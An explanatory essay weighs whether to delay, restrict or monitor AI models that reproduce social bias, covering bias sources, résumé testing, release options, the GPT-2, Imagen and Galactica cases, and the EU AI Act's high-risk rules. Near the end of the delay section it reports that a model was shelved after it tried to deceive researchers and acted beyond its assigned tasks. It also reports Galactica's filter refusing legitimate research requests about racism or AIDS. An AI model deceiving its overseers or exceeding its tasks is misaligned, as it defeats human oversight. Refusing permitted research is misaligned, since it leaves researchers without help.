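# Whether to restrict, monitor or delay capable AI models that reproduce social bias

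## How capable models come to reproduce social bias, and the choices open to those who release them

A general-purpose AI model has many uses that its developer did not choose in advance. The best-known kind, the large language model, learns from a vast collection of text to predict how a passage continues, which enables it to draft letters, write software, summarise research or sort job applications. The text contains people's prejudices about one another, and models repeat some of them. A biased model may screen applications for thousands of employers at once, whereas a prejudiced manager affects only the people who apply to one office. The UK government guidance *LLM Bias* adds that people may accept an automated recommendation less critically because it looks objective. Developers, their customers and governments therefore have to decide what to do with models that are both useful and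 biased.

### Two kinds of harm

Social bias, in its plainest sense, is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people because of a group they belong to, such as race, sex, age, religion or caste. A single odd answer counts only as an error unless answers lean the same way over many trials. In their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) define the term more narrowly, as unequal treatment or outcomes that arise from "historical and structural power asymmetries", and acknowledge that any such definition is subjective. A screening tool that marked down men who applied for nursing posts would be biased in the plain sense, but whether it met the narrower definition would depend on how one interprets history. The plain sense has the practical advantage that people can agree on a measurement before they agree on its causes.

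Researchers usually divide the resulting harm into representational and allocational harm. Representational harm comes from the way a model portrays a group, for example through stereotypes or by leaving the group out. Allocational harm occurs when a group unfairly loses out on jobs, loans, medical care or other goods.

Representational harm can occur in the stories that chatbots write. For *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI-testing company Giskard, asked 23 models for short stories in ten languages. Each request fixed one trait of the main character and left the model to supply the rest. In every language, some models made characters with administrative support jobs women far more often than their other characters. No single story of this sort is objectionable, since many people in these jobs are women. The harm comes from the repetition,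 which a reader could not notice from only one of the 650,000 stories.

A hiring tool causes allocational harm if it reads résumés and recommends fewer Black applicants for interview than equally qualified white ones. Gallegos and colleagues class this as direct discrimination. They also describe an indirect form, in which a tool never considers an applicant's group but relies on information correlated with it.

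According to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), representational harms often contribute to allocational ones but can also do damage on their own. The paper cites the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins on how stereotypes serve to justify oppression. The two kinds of harm also differ for policy, because a regulator can forbid a decision such as refusing a loan, or an auditor can examine it, but a slant spread over millions of stories involves no single decision where either could intervene.

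### Where bias enters

The first source of bias is the training text. During pre-training, the long first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next word, and so picks up which words tend to appear together. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 snapshots of models at different stages. Its main tests present pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italy full of lazy people and one that calls it full of diligent people, and record which the model rates as more probable. In a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% or so of pre-training, while the model was learning general language skills, and then levelled off.

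The same team measured how much more often than chance the words in each stereotype occur together in the training text. This measure was unrelated to the model's preferences at the start of training but correlated with them from step 2,000 onward. The evidence is only correlational, and the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Still, it fits a simple explanation, that a model trained to predict words learns stereotypes as it learns other regularities of language.

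Developers choose which sources to train on and run automatic filters to discard junk and abuse, but these filters remove some groups' language more often than others'. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 public training collections for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In one large general-purpose collection, only 0.007% of documents contained it. Of 16 filters, 13 were more likely to remove it than to remove the English associated with white Americans. Some of the text that remains poorly reflects how people talk, because it comes from song lyrics or from corporate social media accounts that imitate the dialect. Annotators who speak the variety judged that about a quarter of the remaining passages in one collection reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed little on which ones.

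Yahia and colleagues compared 25 recipes for training data and found that filtering had no dependable effect on bias. Leaving out Reddit text brought gender scores closer to even on both of their tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top-rated tenth of documents raised the bias score by 3.7 percentage points for one collection and lowered it by almost 1.9 for another.

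After pre-training, developers tune a language model on human preferences. Annotators compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Any bias in the scores therefore enters the language model's training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on a standard set of conversations and on the same conversations rewritten in African American Language. On the rewritten text, the reward models agreed with the reference preferences 4 percentage points less often on average, and they favoured replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in the dialect. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly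 and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

A reward model's bias can run in different directions on different topics. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found that five leading reward models preferred sentences that contradict stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred stereotypical sentences about gender and occupation. When the results were averaged, the two tendencies cancelled out and the models looked neutral.

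Tuning undid rather little of the social bias in the small models that Yahia and colleagues studied. They copied internal signals from a model before tuning into the same model after tuning, and the old signals restored the stereotyped preference about as well as the tuned model's own. They conclude that effective correction has to happen during pre-training. That goes somewhat further than their evidence, which consists of sentence probabilities, an imperfect guide to what a tuned chatbot writes when asked a question. But the evidence suggests that a polite model may still carry the associations it learned in pre-training.

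A company that builds a product on a model then adds its own written instructions, the system prompt, which users normally cannot see. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, information about the user's demographic group in either the system prompt or the user's message. All six described groups in more biased terms when the information was in the system prompt, and the placement could also shift how they ranked groups for scarce resources. Those models are now old, but the arrangement that worried the researchers does not depend on the model. The developer writes one layer of instructions, the product company writes another, and often nobody sees all the instructions. Instructions can also reduce bias, depending on their wording. In the story experiment, telling models to avoid stereotypes reduced the harmful associations,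 but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

Finally, a model that looks fair in a laboratory test can show bias in realistic use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes this in models that screened job candidates. Simple instructions against bias had seemed sufficient in pared-down experiments. But racial and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

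Greater capability does not by itself stop a model from reproducing social bias in these ways. A model that predicts human writing better also predicts human prejudice better, unless something in its training works against that. Capability helps most where a question has a right answer. One common test describes two men of different races at a courthouse and asks which of them uses drugs. The passage does not contain the answer, and a strong model learns to say that it cannot know. A request for a story about an administrator has no right answer. Le Jeune and colleagues report that Claude Opus scores 99.7% on the question-answering test. In their own story experiment, however, larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models with higher public rankings produced slightly more harmful associations. In *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025),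 a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 solved puzzles more accurately than the 8-billion version, but on the harder puzzles neither was consistently less biased.

However, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting a model reason before it answers sharply reduced implicit bias in GPT and Claude models. In Gemini and Llama models, the change was small and not statistically significant. So a particular ability can reduce a particular bias in some model families, but this doesn't guarantee that bias will disappear simply because models become more capable.

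### One pair of résumés

The usual tool for finding unequal treatment is the matched-pair test, which gives a model two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership and compares the outputs. Suppose an employer uses a model to screen applicants for an accounting post. A tester makes two copies of a résumé with eight years' experience and a professional qualification, changing only the name, so that one is for Claire Baker and the other for Latoya Baker. The tester submits each copy in a fresh session, with the same instructions, and asks for a score out of ten. The model gives Claire 8 and Latoya 7.

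The difference in scores could come from the name or from chance, because many models give slightly different answers to identical requests. The tester therefore repeats both submissions many times, then does the same with other résumés and names. Suppose the tool recommends interviews for 50 of every 100 résumés with names like Claire's and 45 of every 100 with names like Latoya's. The gap is five percentage points. The impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, is 45/50, or 0.9.

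The same method works on conversation but requires more judgement. Gallegos and colleagues give the example of a request for advice in which only the data engineer's sex changes. The man gets tips on finding useful data sources, while the woman is told to develop her technical skills. Neither answer is false, so the tester has to decide which differences are worth recording.

A tool can pass this test and still be biased. A first name can suggest class or age as well as race, so it is unclear which of these the test has measured. More seriously, the method misses indirect discrimination. If a tool marks down anyone with a gap in employment, Claire and Martin get the same low score for the same gap, and the test detects no bias, even though women have such gaps more often. And as the hiring experiments showed, a result obtained with résumés alone may change when a company adds its own instructions.

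### Who can still correct the model

Developers have options between publishing a finished model in full and keeping it private. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual release, hosted access, access by programming interface, downloadable models, and fully open systems whose training data and code are also public. Her main point is that each step towards openness lets more outsiders examine a model but leaves the developer fewer ways to control it. The levels below adapt hers to the problem of bias.

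| Choice | Who can use the model | Who can still correct or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | The developer, fully |
| Gated access | Approved people or organisations | The developer, if it hosts the model; it cannot count on recalling downloaded copies |
| Staged release | A wider group, or a larger version, at each step | The developer can halt the next step; undoing an earlier one requires that the model was hosted |
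| Hosted release with use restrictions | Anyone who accepts the rules | The developer, which can also cut off customers who break the rules |
| Hosted release with monitoring | The public | The developer, which can change the model or return to an earlier version |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Each holder can correct its own copy; nobody can withdraw them all |

The important difference among these release options is between hosted models and open weights. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which proposes tighter control of the most capable systems, lists four powers this gives the provider: monitoring use, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. A developer that releases open weights publishes the model's parameters for download and loses all of these powers over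 each downloaded copy.

Gated and staged release depend on keeping the weights secure. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Stability AI took a similar approach with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering a hosted version first, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman considers gates on downloadable models unreliable because approved users can pass copies to colleagues, though she thinks the gates still have some value.

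Some ways of correcting a model are much more thorough than others. A provider can rewrite the system prompt or block certain outputs within hours. Retraining on different text is slow and expensive, but it may be the only thorough remedy if the small-model findings on pre-training carry over to large models. Researchers in the hiring study used an intermediate remedy. They located the directions in a model's internal activity that encode race and gender and neutralised them, which brought the gaps below 2.5% in every scenario they tested. This requires access to the model's internals, which the provider of a hosted model has but its ordinary customers do not. Anyone who downloads open weights also has that access. A provider that releases open weights therefore can't correct every copy, but many other people can correct their own copies or make them worse. Toh and Jain, who oppose open release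 at the frontier, grant that it allows independent audits and adaptation to neglected languages.

Those who release a model can delay its release, restrict who may use it and for what, or monitor its behaviour afterwards. Delay achieves little unless the developer uses the time to find and reduce faults. Monitoring is useful mainly when someone has the power or the duty to act on the results. Restrictions can be limited to particular uses, such as ranking job applicants, while still allowing chemists to use the model in their work.

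Developers can combine restriction, monitoring and delay. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), an early account from DeepMind, already listed limits on access and use as measures to pursue alongside better training data. The UK guidance for teams building applications combines all three. Under this guidance, teams should block a launch when bias exceeds a set threshold, require human approval of decisions in the most critical uses, and sample live traffic so that a critical system can revert automatically to the last version known to be fair. The combination is harder to maintain with open weights. A developer can delay publication and attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it cannot monitor how copies are used after release.

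There are four competing positions on whether to restrict, monitor or delay capable models that reproduce social bias. The first is to delay a model's release until its developer has reduced the bias to an acceptable level. The second is to release the model but restrict its use in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and medical care. The third is to release it widely, monitor how it behaves and correct faults as they appear. The fourth is that social bias is not a reason to restrict a model at all.

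## The case for holding a model back until its bias is reduced

Supporters of delay want developers to show that a model's bias is acceptably low before releasing it. Developers more often release first and repair faults as users report them. The argument for waiting draws on four considerations: the burden of proof, the lack of consent from those harmed, the impossibility of recalling copies, and the effect of biased output on later models. These considerations differ in strength, and some apply much more to open weights than to hosted models.

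### Why the developer should wait

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else. It chose the training text, has the staff and computers to run tests, and earns money from the release. The people the model misdescribes or marks down have none of these advantages. An applicant who loses an interview to a biased screening tool may not know that a model read the résumé, and cannot see how it scored other people. If harmed people had to prove their case before a developer had to act, much of the harm would go undiscovered. Supporters of delay therefore place the burden of proof on the developer. This follows the precautionary principle, under which a serious possible harm is reason for caution before the evidence is complete.

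Much of this reasoning comes from an influential paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) point out that when a language model is part of a system for classifying people, its bias is largely invisible to both the system's operators and the people it classifies. They add that a model's text can enter public discussion without anyone being accountable for it. They conclude that developers of systems that imitate people need to understand the later effects in order to "block foreseeable harm".

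The argument from consent is that people who use a chatbot accept some risk of bad answers in exchange for its help, but people who appear as stereotypes in somebody else's story, or whom an employer scores with a model, have not accepted any risk. Bender and colleagues argue that anyone comparing risks and benefits has to consider who gets which. Voice assistants, for instance, mainly help people who can afford the device and speak a language variety it handles well. They also expect the harms of biased models to fall mostly on groups that already face discrimination.

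A strict requirement of consent would rule out nearly everything, since newspapers and school textbooks also portray people who never agreed to it. The argument has more force as a complaint that one group bears the harm while another receives the benefit. That complaint is weaker when the same people receive both, as when a model that stereotypes deaf people also captions speech for them.

Releasing open weights too early is also harder to correct than releasing them too late, because a developer cannot recall the copies if it later finds a serious bias. This argument is much weaker for hosted models, which the provider can fix after release, but some consequences are still permanent. A rejected job applicant does not get the job when the provider fixes the model six months later. Waiting also has permanent consequences for people who needed the model's help in the meantime.

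Finally, biased output may make later models more biased. People publish text that a model wrote, developers collect it from the web, and the next model learns from it. Bender and colleagues expected this cycle to spread and even amplify stereotypes. They also warned of "value-lock", in which models keep repeating the language that was current when developers collected their training text. Social movements change how people write. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and updated articles about earlier incidents. A model trained before then would have kept reproducing the earlier, less complete coverage.

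The worry about later training also applies to hosted models, since withdrawing a model does not remove the text people have already published with it. In 2021, however, this was a forecast, and the paper gives no estimate of how much biased text would reach later models this way. As a possible alternative to delay, Bender and colleagues ask whether developers could watermark synthetic text so that others can detect it. A developer could then leave such text out of its training data.

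### What Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked of developers

Most of Bender and colleagues' recommendations concern the period before training, well before any decision about release. They wanted developers to begin by weighing the environmental impact and financial cost, then budget for documentation and collect only as much text as they could document properly. The documentation should record why they chose the data, which uses the model suits, how it performs under various conditions, and who could suffer from its errors or misuse. Bender and colleagues thought this was possible even for a general-purpose model, because a developer can still examine its likely uses.

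Bender and colleagues also suggested exercises for finding problems early. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to find out why. A team building a hiring model might imagine that a newspaper has reported that its model rejects women who took time off to raise children, and then ask which of its own decisions allowed that. Value sensitive design is a group of methods for identifying everyone a product affects, including people who never use it, and designing around what they care about. Bender and colleagues wanted this work to come first because researchers who are deeply committed to a plan are less likely to change it when they see evidence of harm.

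Starting early makes sense if later tuning removes little of the bias, as in the small models described earlier. Filtering the training text did not dependably help those models, and Bender and colleagues also doubted that filters work well. The makers of one large collection discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which would also have removed writing by and for LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues preferred choosing good sources to removing bad ones, but offered no experiment showing that this produces a less biased model.

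They also did not set a level of bias at which release becomes acceptable, and they gave reasons to doubt that any audit could certify a model as free of bias. Automatic tools that score text can themselves be biased. One toxicity scorer gave worse ratings to sentences that mentioned marginalised groups. Auditors also have to know in advance which groups to test, and audits tended to start from the categories in American law, which may miss people who face prejudice elsewhere. Requiring developers to wait until all bias has gone would therefore delay release indefinitely. A workable, narrower rule would require the developer to name the groups, uses and tests in advance and set a threshold for each, much like the UK guidance for teams to block a launch above a set level of bias.

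Bender and colleagues also considered how slowing down might harm the groups they wanted to protect. Better language models had improved speech recognition, which can provide captions for deaf people. They answered that the largest models were usually too slow for live captions and that researchers could look for other ways to improve captioning. If large models proved essential, developers could try to keep using them for captions while limiting the harm from generated text. This was reasonable in 2021, when they could describe much of the gain from larger models as higher scores on artificial tests. Large models have since become useful in far more kinds of work, so a delay of the same length now deprives people of more.

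### GPT-2: nine months of staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI held back the larger versions mainly because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. Bias was not the reason for the delay, although OpenAI studied it during those months.

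OpenAI learned a good deal about misuse in those nine months. It partnered with four research organisations to study GPT-2, including versions it had not yet released. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories the model had written. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and this small gap made OpenAI more willing to release the full version. Another team showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also monitored online forums, where it found people discussing misuse but little sign that they were carrying it out.

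To study bias, OpenAI gave the two largest versions short openings, such as "The criminal", and sorted at least 100 continuations of each. The models usually made the criminal a man, most often described police suspects as white or black, and associated God with Christianity. When given a sentence in Bangla, they often continued in English or in meaningless characters. The two versions did not differ significantly on gender, race or religion, although samples of about this size could miss a modest difference.

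The 774-million-parameter version had similar biases and had been public since August, so holding back the full version for three more months can have done little to limit them. The tests also showed how hard it is to decide what counts as a fault. Solaiman and colleagues noted that 73% of people arrested in the United States in 2017 were men. A story about a male criminal may therefore reflect arrest figures, prejudice or both, and a developer that promises to wait until bias falls has to decide which it is trying to remove.

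OpenAI did not report reducing any of these biases before the final release. *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes running the tests and publishing a model card, a public document that warns users of a model's known problems. A partner at the University of Oregon was still developing a fuller set of tests. So the delay improved what people knew about GPT-2's bias but did not reduce it. The next model in the series, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. Bender and colleagues cite research that found models like it could produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts.

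According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, more than five groups had told the company by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, others had released models larger than the one OpenAI was still holding back. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

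### Imagen: a model withheld partly for its bias

In 2022, Google announced Imagen, which turns written descriptions into pictures. Human raters preferred its pictures to those of four other systems, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2. But Google released neither the code nor a public demonstration, citing inherited social bias as one reason.

Saharia, Chan and colleagues trace Imagen's bias to its training data in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. Nearly half of the pictures and captions came from a public collection taken from the web, in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The part of Imagen that interprets descriptions had learned from unfiltered web text. In small internal tests, the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google's team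 also feared that people would use the model for harassment and misinformation, and acknowledged concerns that people had not consented to having their data in such collections. Google Research's shorter public statement, *Imagen*, ruled out public use "without further safeguards in place".

Google also had a quality reason to be cautious about pictures of people. Raters judged an Imagen picture more realistic than a real photograph 39.5% of the time overall, and 43.9% of the time when pictures of people were excluded. So although bias was a real reason to withhold the model, the case does not show what Google would have done if bias had been its only fault.

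Google marked Imagen's pictures with visible watermarks. After the announcement, it also ran experiments on how the model portrayed people and cultures, and explored possible remedies. Google's *How AI creates photorealistic images from text* lists these steps but reports no measured reduction in bias. By November 2022, the public was already using image generators from OpenAI and Stability AI. Google then offered a demonstration in which users could create only cityscapes and monsters, according to Gizmodo's *Google Will Let You Experiment With Its AI Image Generator…But Barely*. This limit did more to keep the model away from portraits of people, where much of the known bias lay, than to correct that bias.

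Google began selling businesses access to Imagen in the summer of 2023, a little over a year after withholding the model. *Generative AI support on Vertex AI is now generally available* (Yang, 2023) announced in June that Google's platform for such models was open to customers. A month later, Google Cloud made Imagen generally available there, advertising "studio-grade images at scale".

In 2024 Google overcorrected for bias in its image generation, which then produced false images. It showed a Black man among the American Founding Fathers, and a Black man and an Asian woman as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google apologised, according to VentureBeat's *Google introduces Imagen 3, its highest quality text-to-image model*. Two years after Imagen, Google still had no dependable way to portray groups of people fairly and accurately. A longer wait would have helped only if the company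 had been close to finding one.

### Galactica: three days in public

Meta built Galactica, a language model for scientists, to summarise research, solve mathematical problems, write code and annotate molecules and proteins. It trained the model on 48 million papers, textbooks, lecture notes and other scientific sources. In Meta's own tests, Galactica showed less toxicity and bias than several other models. Meta opened a public demonstration in November 2022 and took it down three days later.

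Critics of Galactica, Meta's language model for scientists, complained that its text was false or prejudiced but sounded authoritative. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reports that users could easily get it to write scientific-sounding passages on racist and offensive themes. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found its answers wrong or biased every time and called them dangerous. The biologist Carl Bergstrom also reported incorrect results. MIT Technology Review called the output "biased and incorrect nonsense", in an article that *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* (2022) quotes at length. A tool for scientists can do particular harm because a prejudice written up as a research finding may persuade people who would dismiss it on social media.

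Meta tried to prevent offensive text with a filter that refused some requests mentioning racism or AIDS and displayed a message reminding users that this was a scientific model. This left researchers studying either subject without help. Leaving out a subject that matters most to certain groups can itself be a representational harm, so a crude remedy for bias may add to the bias.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the critics had deprived people of something useful. In a message that Stuff (2022) reproduces, LeCun wrote that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it", and asked the critics whether they were happy. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, gave Galactica a more qualified defence in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, which also reports LeCun's reply that the misuse people feared had largely not happened,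 though a three-day trial could hardly settle whether it would. Some users had found the demonstration promising. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, still called Galactica a good model and told VentureBeat that people kept asking for it (*What Meta learned from Galactica*).

Both sides tended to exaggerate what the withdrawal did. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* notes that the code remained available for anyone to use, and Meta told researchers that they could still have the models. A laboratory with programmers and suitable computers therefore lost very little, while a schoolteacher or doctor with only a web browser lost the tool entirely. Anyone with some technical skill could still use the model to mass-produce racist pseudo-science. The withdrawal was mainly a response to false information, so it is weak evidence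 of how Meta would have treated bias alone.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica appeared. Like Galactica, ChatGPT gave confident answers that were untrue, as OpenAI acknowledged, yet it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Meta did not bring back Galactica's public demonstration in that time. When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get access. LeCun explained that people had responded to Galactica's open release with "vitriol". But approved users could download Llama, and a week later someone posted a link to its weights on a public forum, according to AIPressRoom.

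### Whether rivals make waiting pointless

One objection to delay is that another developer will soon release a similar model, and these cases largely support it. Stable Diffusion reached the public within months of Google's decision to withhold Imagen. Before the end of the year, people were using ChatGPT for the kind of confident writing that had led to Galactica's withdrawal. GPT-2 took longer to match. In August 2019, six months after it was announced, nobody had publicly released a full-size model, although several groups could build one. By November, a full-size model was public. A leading developer that acts alone can therefore hope to keep a comparable model from the public for some months. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the developer can fix in that time, a trade-off that economists have modelled formally.

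One company's restraint can lead some other developers to hold back too, so their behaviour should not be treated as fixed. After OpenAI chose staged release, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did the same with Grover, a model that writes news articles, and the company Hugging Face kept back some of its own models. A student in Munich who had planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 decided against it after talking to researchers. But two others, from Brown University, published theirs, partly to prove that it was possible. Restraint by one company will not stop every developer, and after a single open release, a model of that kind can no longer be recalled.

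Suppose a hiring company will use some model this year even if one developer withholds its own. Applicants gain nothing from the delay if the available rival is just as biased, and they are worse off if it is more biased. Delay protects people only where no comparable substitute exists, or where the developer's example or the law also restrains its competitors. A rule covering every developer that sells in a country would achieve more than one company's decision, though it would do little about open-weight models published elsewhere.

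Supporters of delay can also answer that a company is responsible for its own actions. A shop may not sell a heater it knows is faulty just because the shop next door sells the same one. This is a good reply to a developer who uses competitors as an excuse. It justifies the company's own restraint, but does not show that restraint will make anyone safer from biased models.

It is unclear whether any leading developer has delayed a model because of social bias since 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned a release for a different reason. The company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October, because the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed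 apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

The decision shows that a leading company can hold back a major model at a late stage, even in a competitive market. OpenAI was well placed to do so because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier the same month, and two other models launched the week before. It also had a commercial reason to act, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions endangers paying customers. An employer may not notice any harm to itself from a hiring model that underrates some applicants, so the model's developer has less reason to wait unless a regulator or a public commitment gives it one.

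## The case for releasing the model but restricting consequential uses

An alternative to delay is to release the model and attach legal duties to particular uses. Chemists and translators could use the model as soon as it was ready, while a bank would have to deal with the model's bias before using it to assess borrowers.

### Why the rule should follow the use

How much harm a bias does depends on how the model is used. Suppose a model tends to associate one ethnic group with unreliability. If someone asks it for a comic poem, the result may be a stereotyped joke that one person reads. If a bank uses it to assess 10,000 loan applications a year from that group, and the association lowers their approval rate from 60% to 54%, 600 more applications are rejected each year. Withholding the model would prevent both harms, but everyone would also lose its other uses. A rule about lending would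 target the larger harm without restricting those uses.

Bias is also easier to measure in decisions than in creative writing. An auditor can compare approval rates for loan applications, whereas readers may disagree about whether a poem is prejudiced at all. The organisation using a model also often knows details of its use that the developer could not have tested. In the hiring experiments, for instance, the company details in the prompt affected the results. An employer can test the model with its own prompts, which the developer could only have guessed at months earlier.

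Use restrictions also cope better with competition between developers, because a rule about lending binds the bank whichever model it chooses.

### How the EU AI Act regulates high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers of general-purpose models some duties, mainly to document their models and, for the most capable ones, to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Its detailed rules on bias, however, apply to AI systems with a high-risk purpose. A system here means a finished product, such as a résumé-screening service, which may contain a general-purpose model. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Providers outside the EU must comply if they sell there, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

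Some systems are classed as high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts. Most of the high-risk systems that raise questions of social bias are classed that way because Annex III lists their use. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement, migration, the courts and elections, and essential services such as credit, public benefits and health insurance. Within these areas it lists fairly specific tasks, including filtering job applications and assessing creditworthiness, but not, for example, drafting a bank's newsletter.

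A provider can itself decide that its system is not high-risk, even though the use is on the list, if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Providers cannot use this exception for systems that profile people. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a provider that uses the exception must still document its reasoning and enter the system in a public register, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

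Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must adequately represent the people the system will assess. Providers must also test the system against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. But the Act does not set a maximum gap between groups, so the provider of the screening tool in the earlier example could not tell from the Act whether the tool's impact ratio of 0.9 was good enough.

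Testing for racial bias usually requires knowing people's race, which EU privacy law makes hard to record. The Act therefore allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when no alternative, including synthetic data, would work. They must protect the data, not share it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to deployers, and to providers of other systems and models. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits. A company that makes a general chatbot may now process such data under the same conditions, but the amendments expressly create no obligation to look for bias.

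Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Public bodies, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, must also study the likely effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system, but a private employer need not. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an independent assessment before sale, so the maker of a hiring tool certifies its own product.

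If a system does not comply with the rules, the national market surveillance authority can order the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the system. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the same authority.

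The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a developer sold a hiring assistant built on its own model, the AI Office would usually supervise the developer, and national authorities would supervise the employers using it. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the office then has four months to agree or explain why it won't.

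### The deferral to December 2027 and August 2028

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records final approval of a postponement on 29 June 2026. The duties now take effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

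The legislators said they moved the date because standards and official guidance were late and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date would cost companies more than it was worth. The European Commission said the new dates would allow standards and other tools to be in place before the rules applied. The Commission has since published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

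This is a good reason to postpone some of the duties, because a small company that must reduce bias "appropriately", with no agreed method and no authority to ask, may spend a lot on lawyers and very little on testing. It is a weak reason to postpone the deployer's duties to tell people about the system and to have someone competent oversee it, which the deferral also covers. An employer can tell applicants that software is ranking them without a European standard.

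The postponement also widens a gap in the Act. If a system is already on the market when the rules begin, the provider may keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. So a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can sell it to private employers the following year without meeting the new requirements. The exemption existed before, but companies now have 16 more months to qualify for it. Tools built on language models change often, so their providers may lose the exemption fairly soon, though they might also delay improvements to keep it.

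In the meantime, European employers and lenders remain subject to discrimination and data protection law. National Law Review warns companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause in regulation. But until December 2027, the tool's maker has no duty to look for bias before anyone complains.

### The unfinished standard on bias

Much of the practical content of the Act's bias rules is supposed to come from prEN 18283, a draft European standard on managing bias in AI systems. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is writing it. Companies need not follow the standard, but once the EU has formally adopted it, authorities will presume that a provider that follows it has met the legal requirements it covers. Companies will therefore have a strong reason to do what the standard recommends and little reason to do more.

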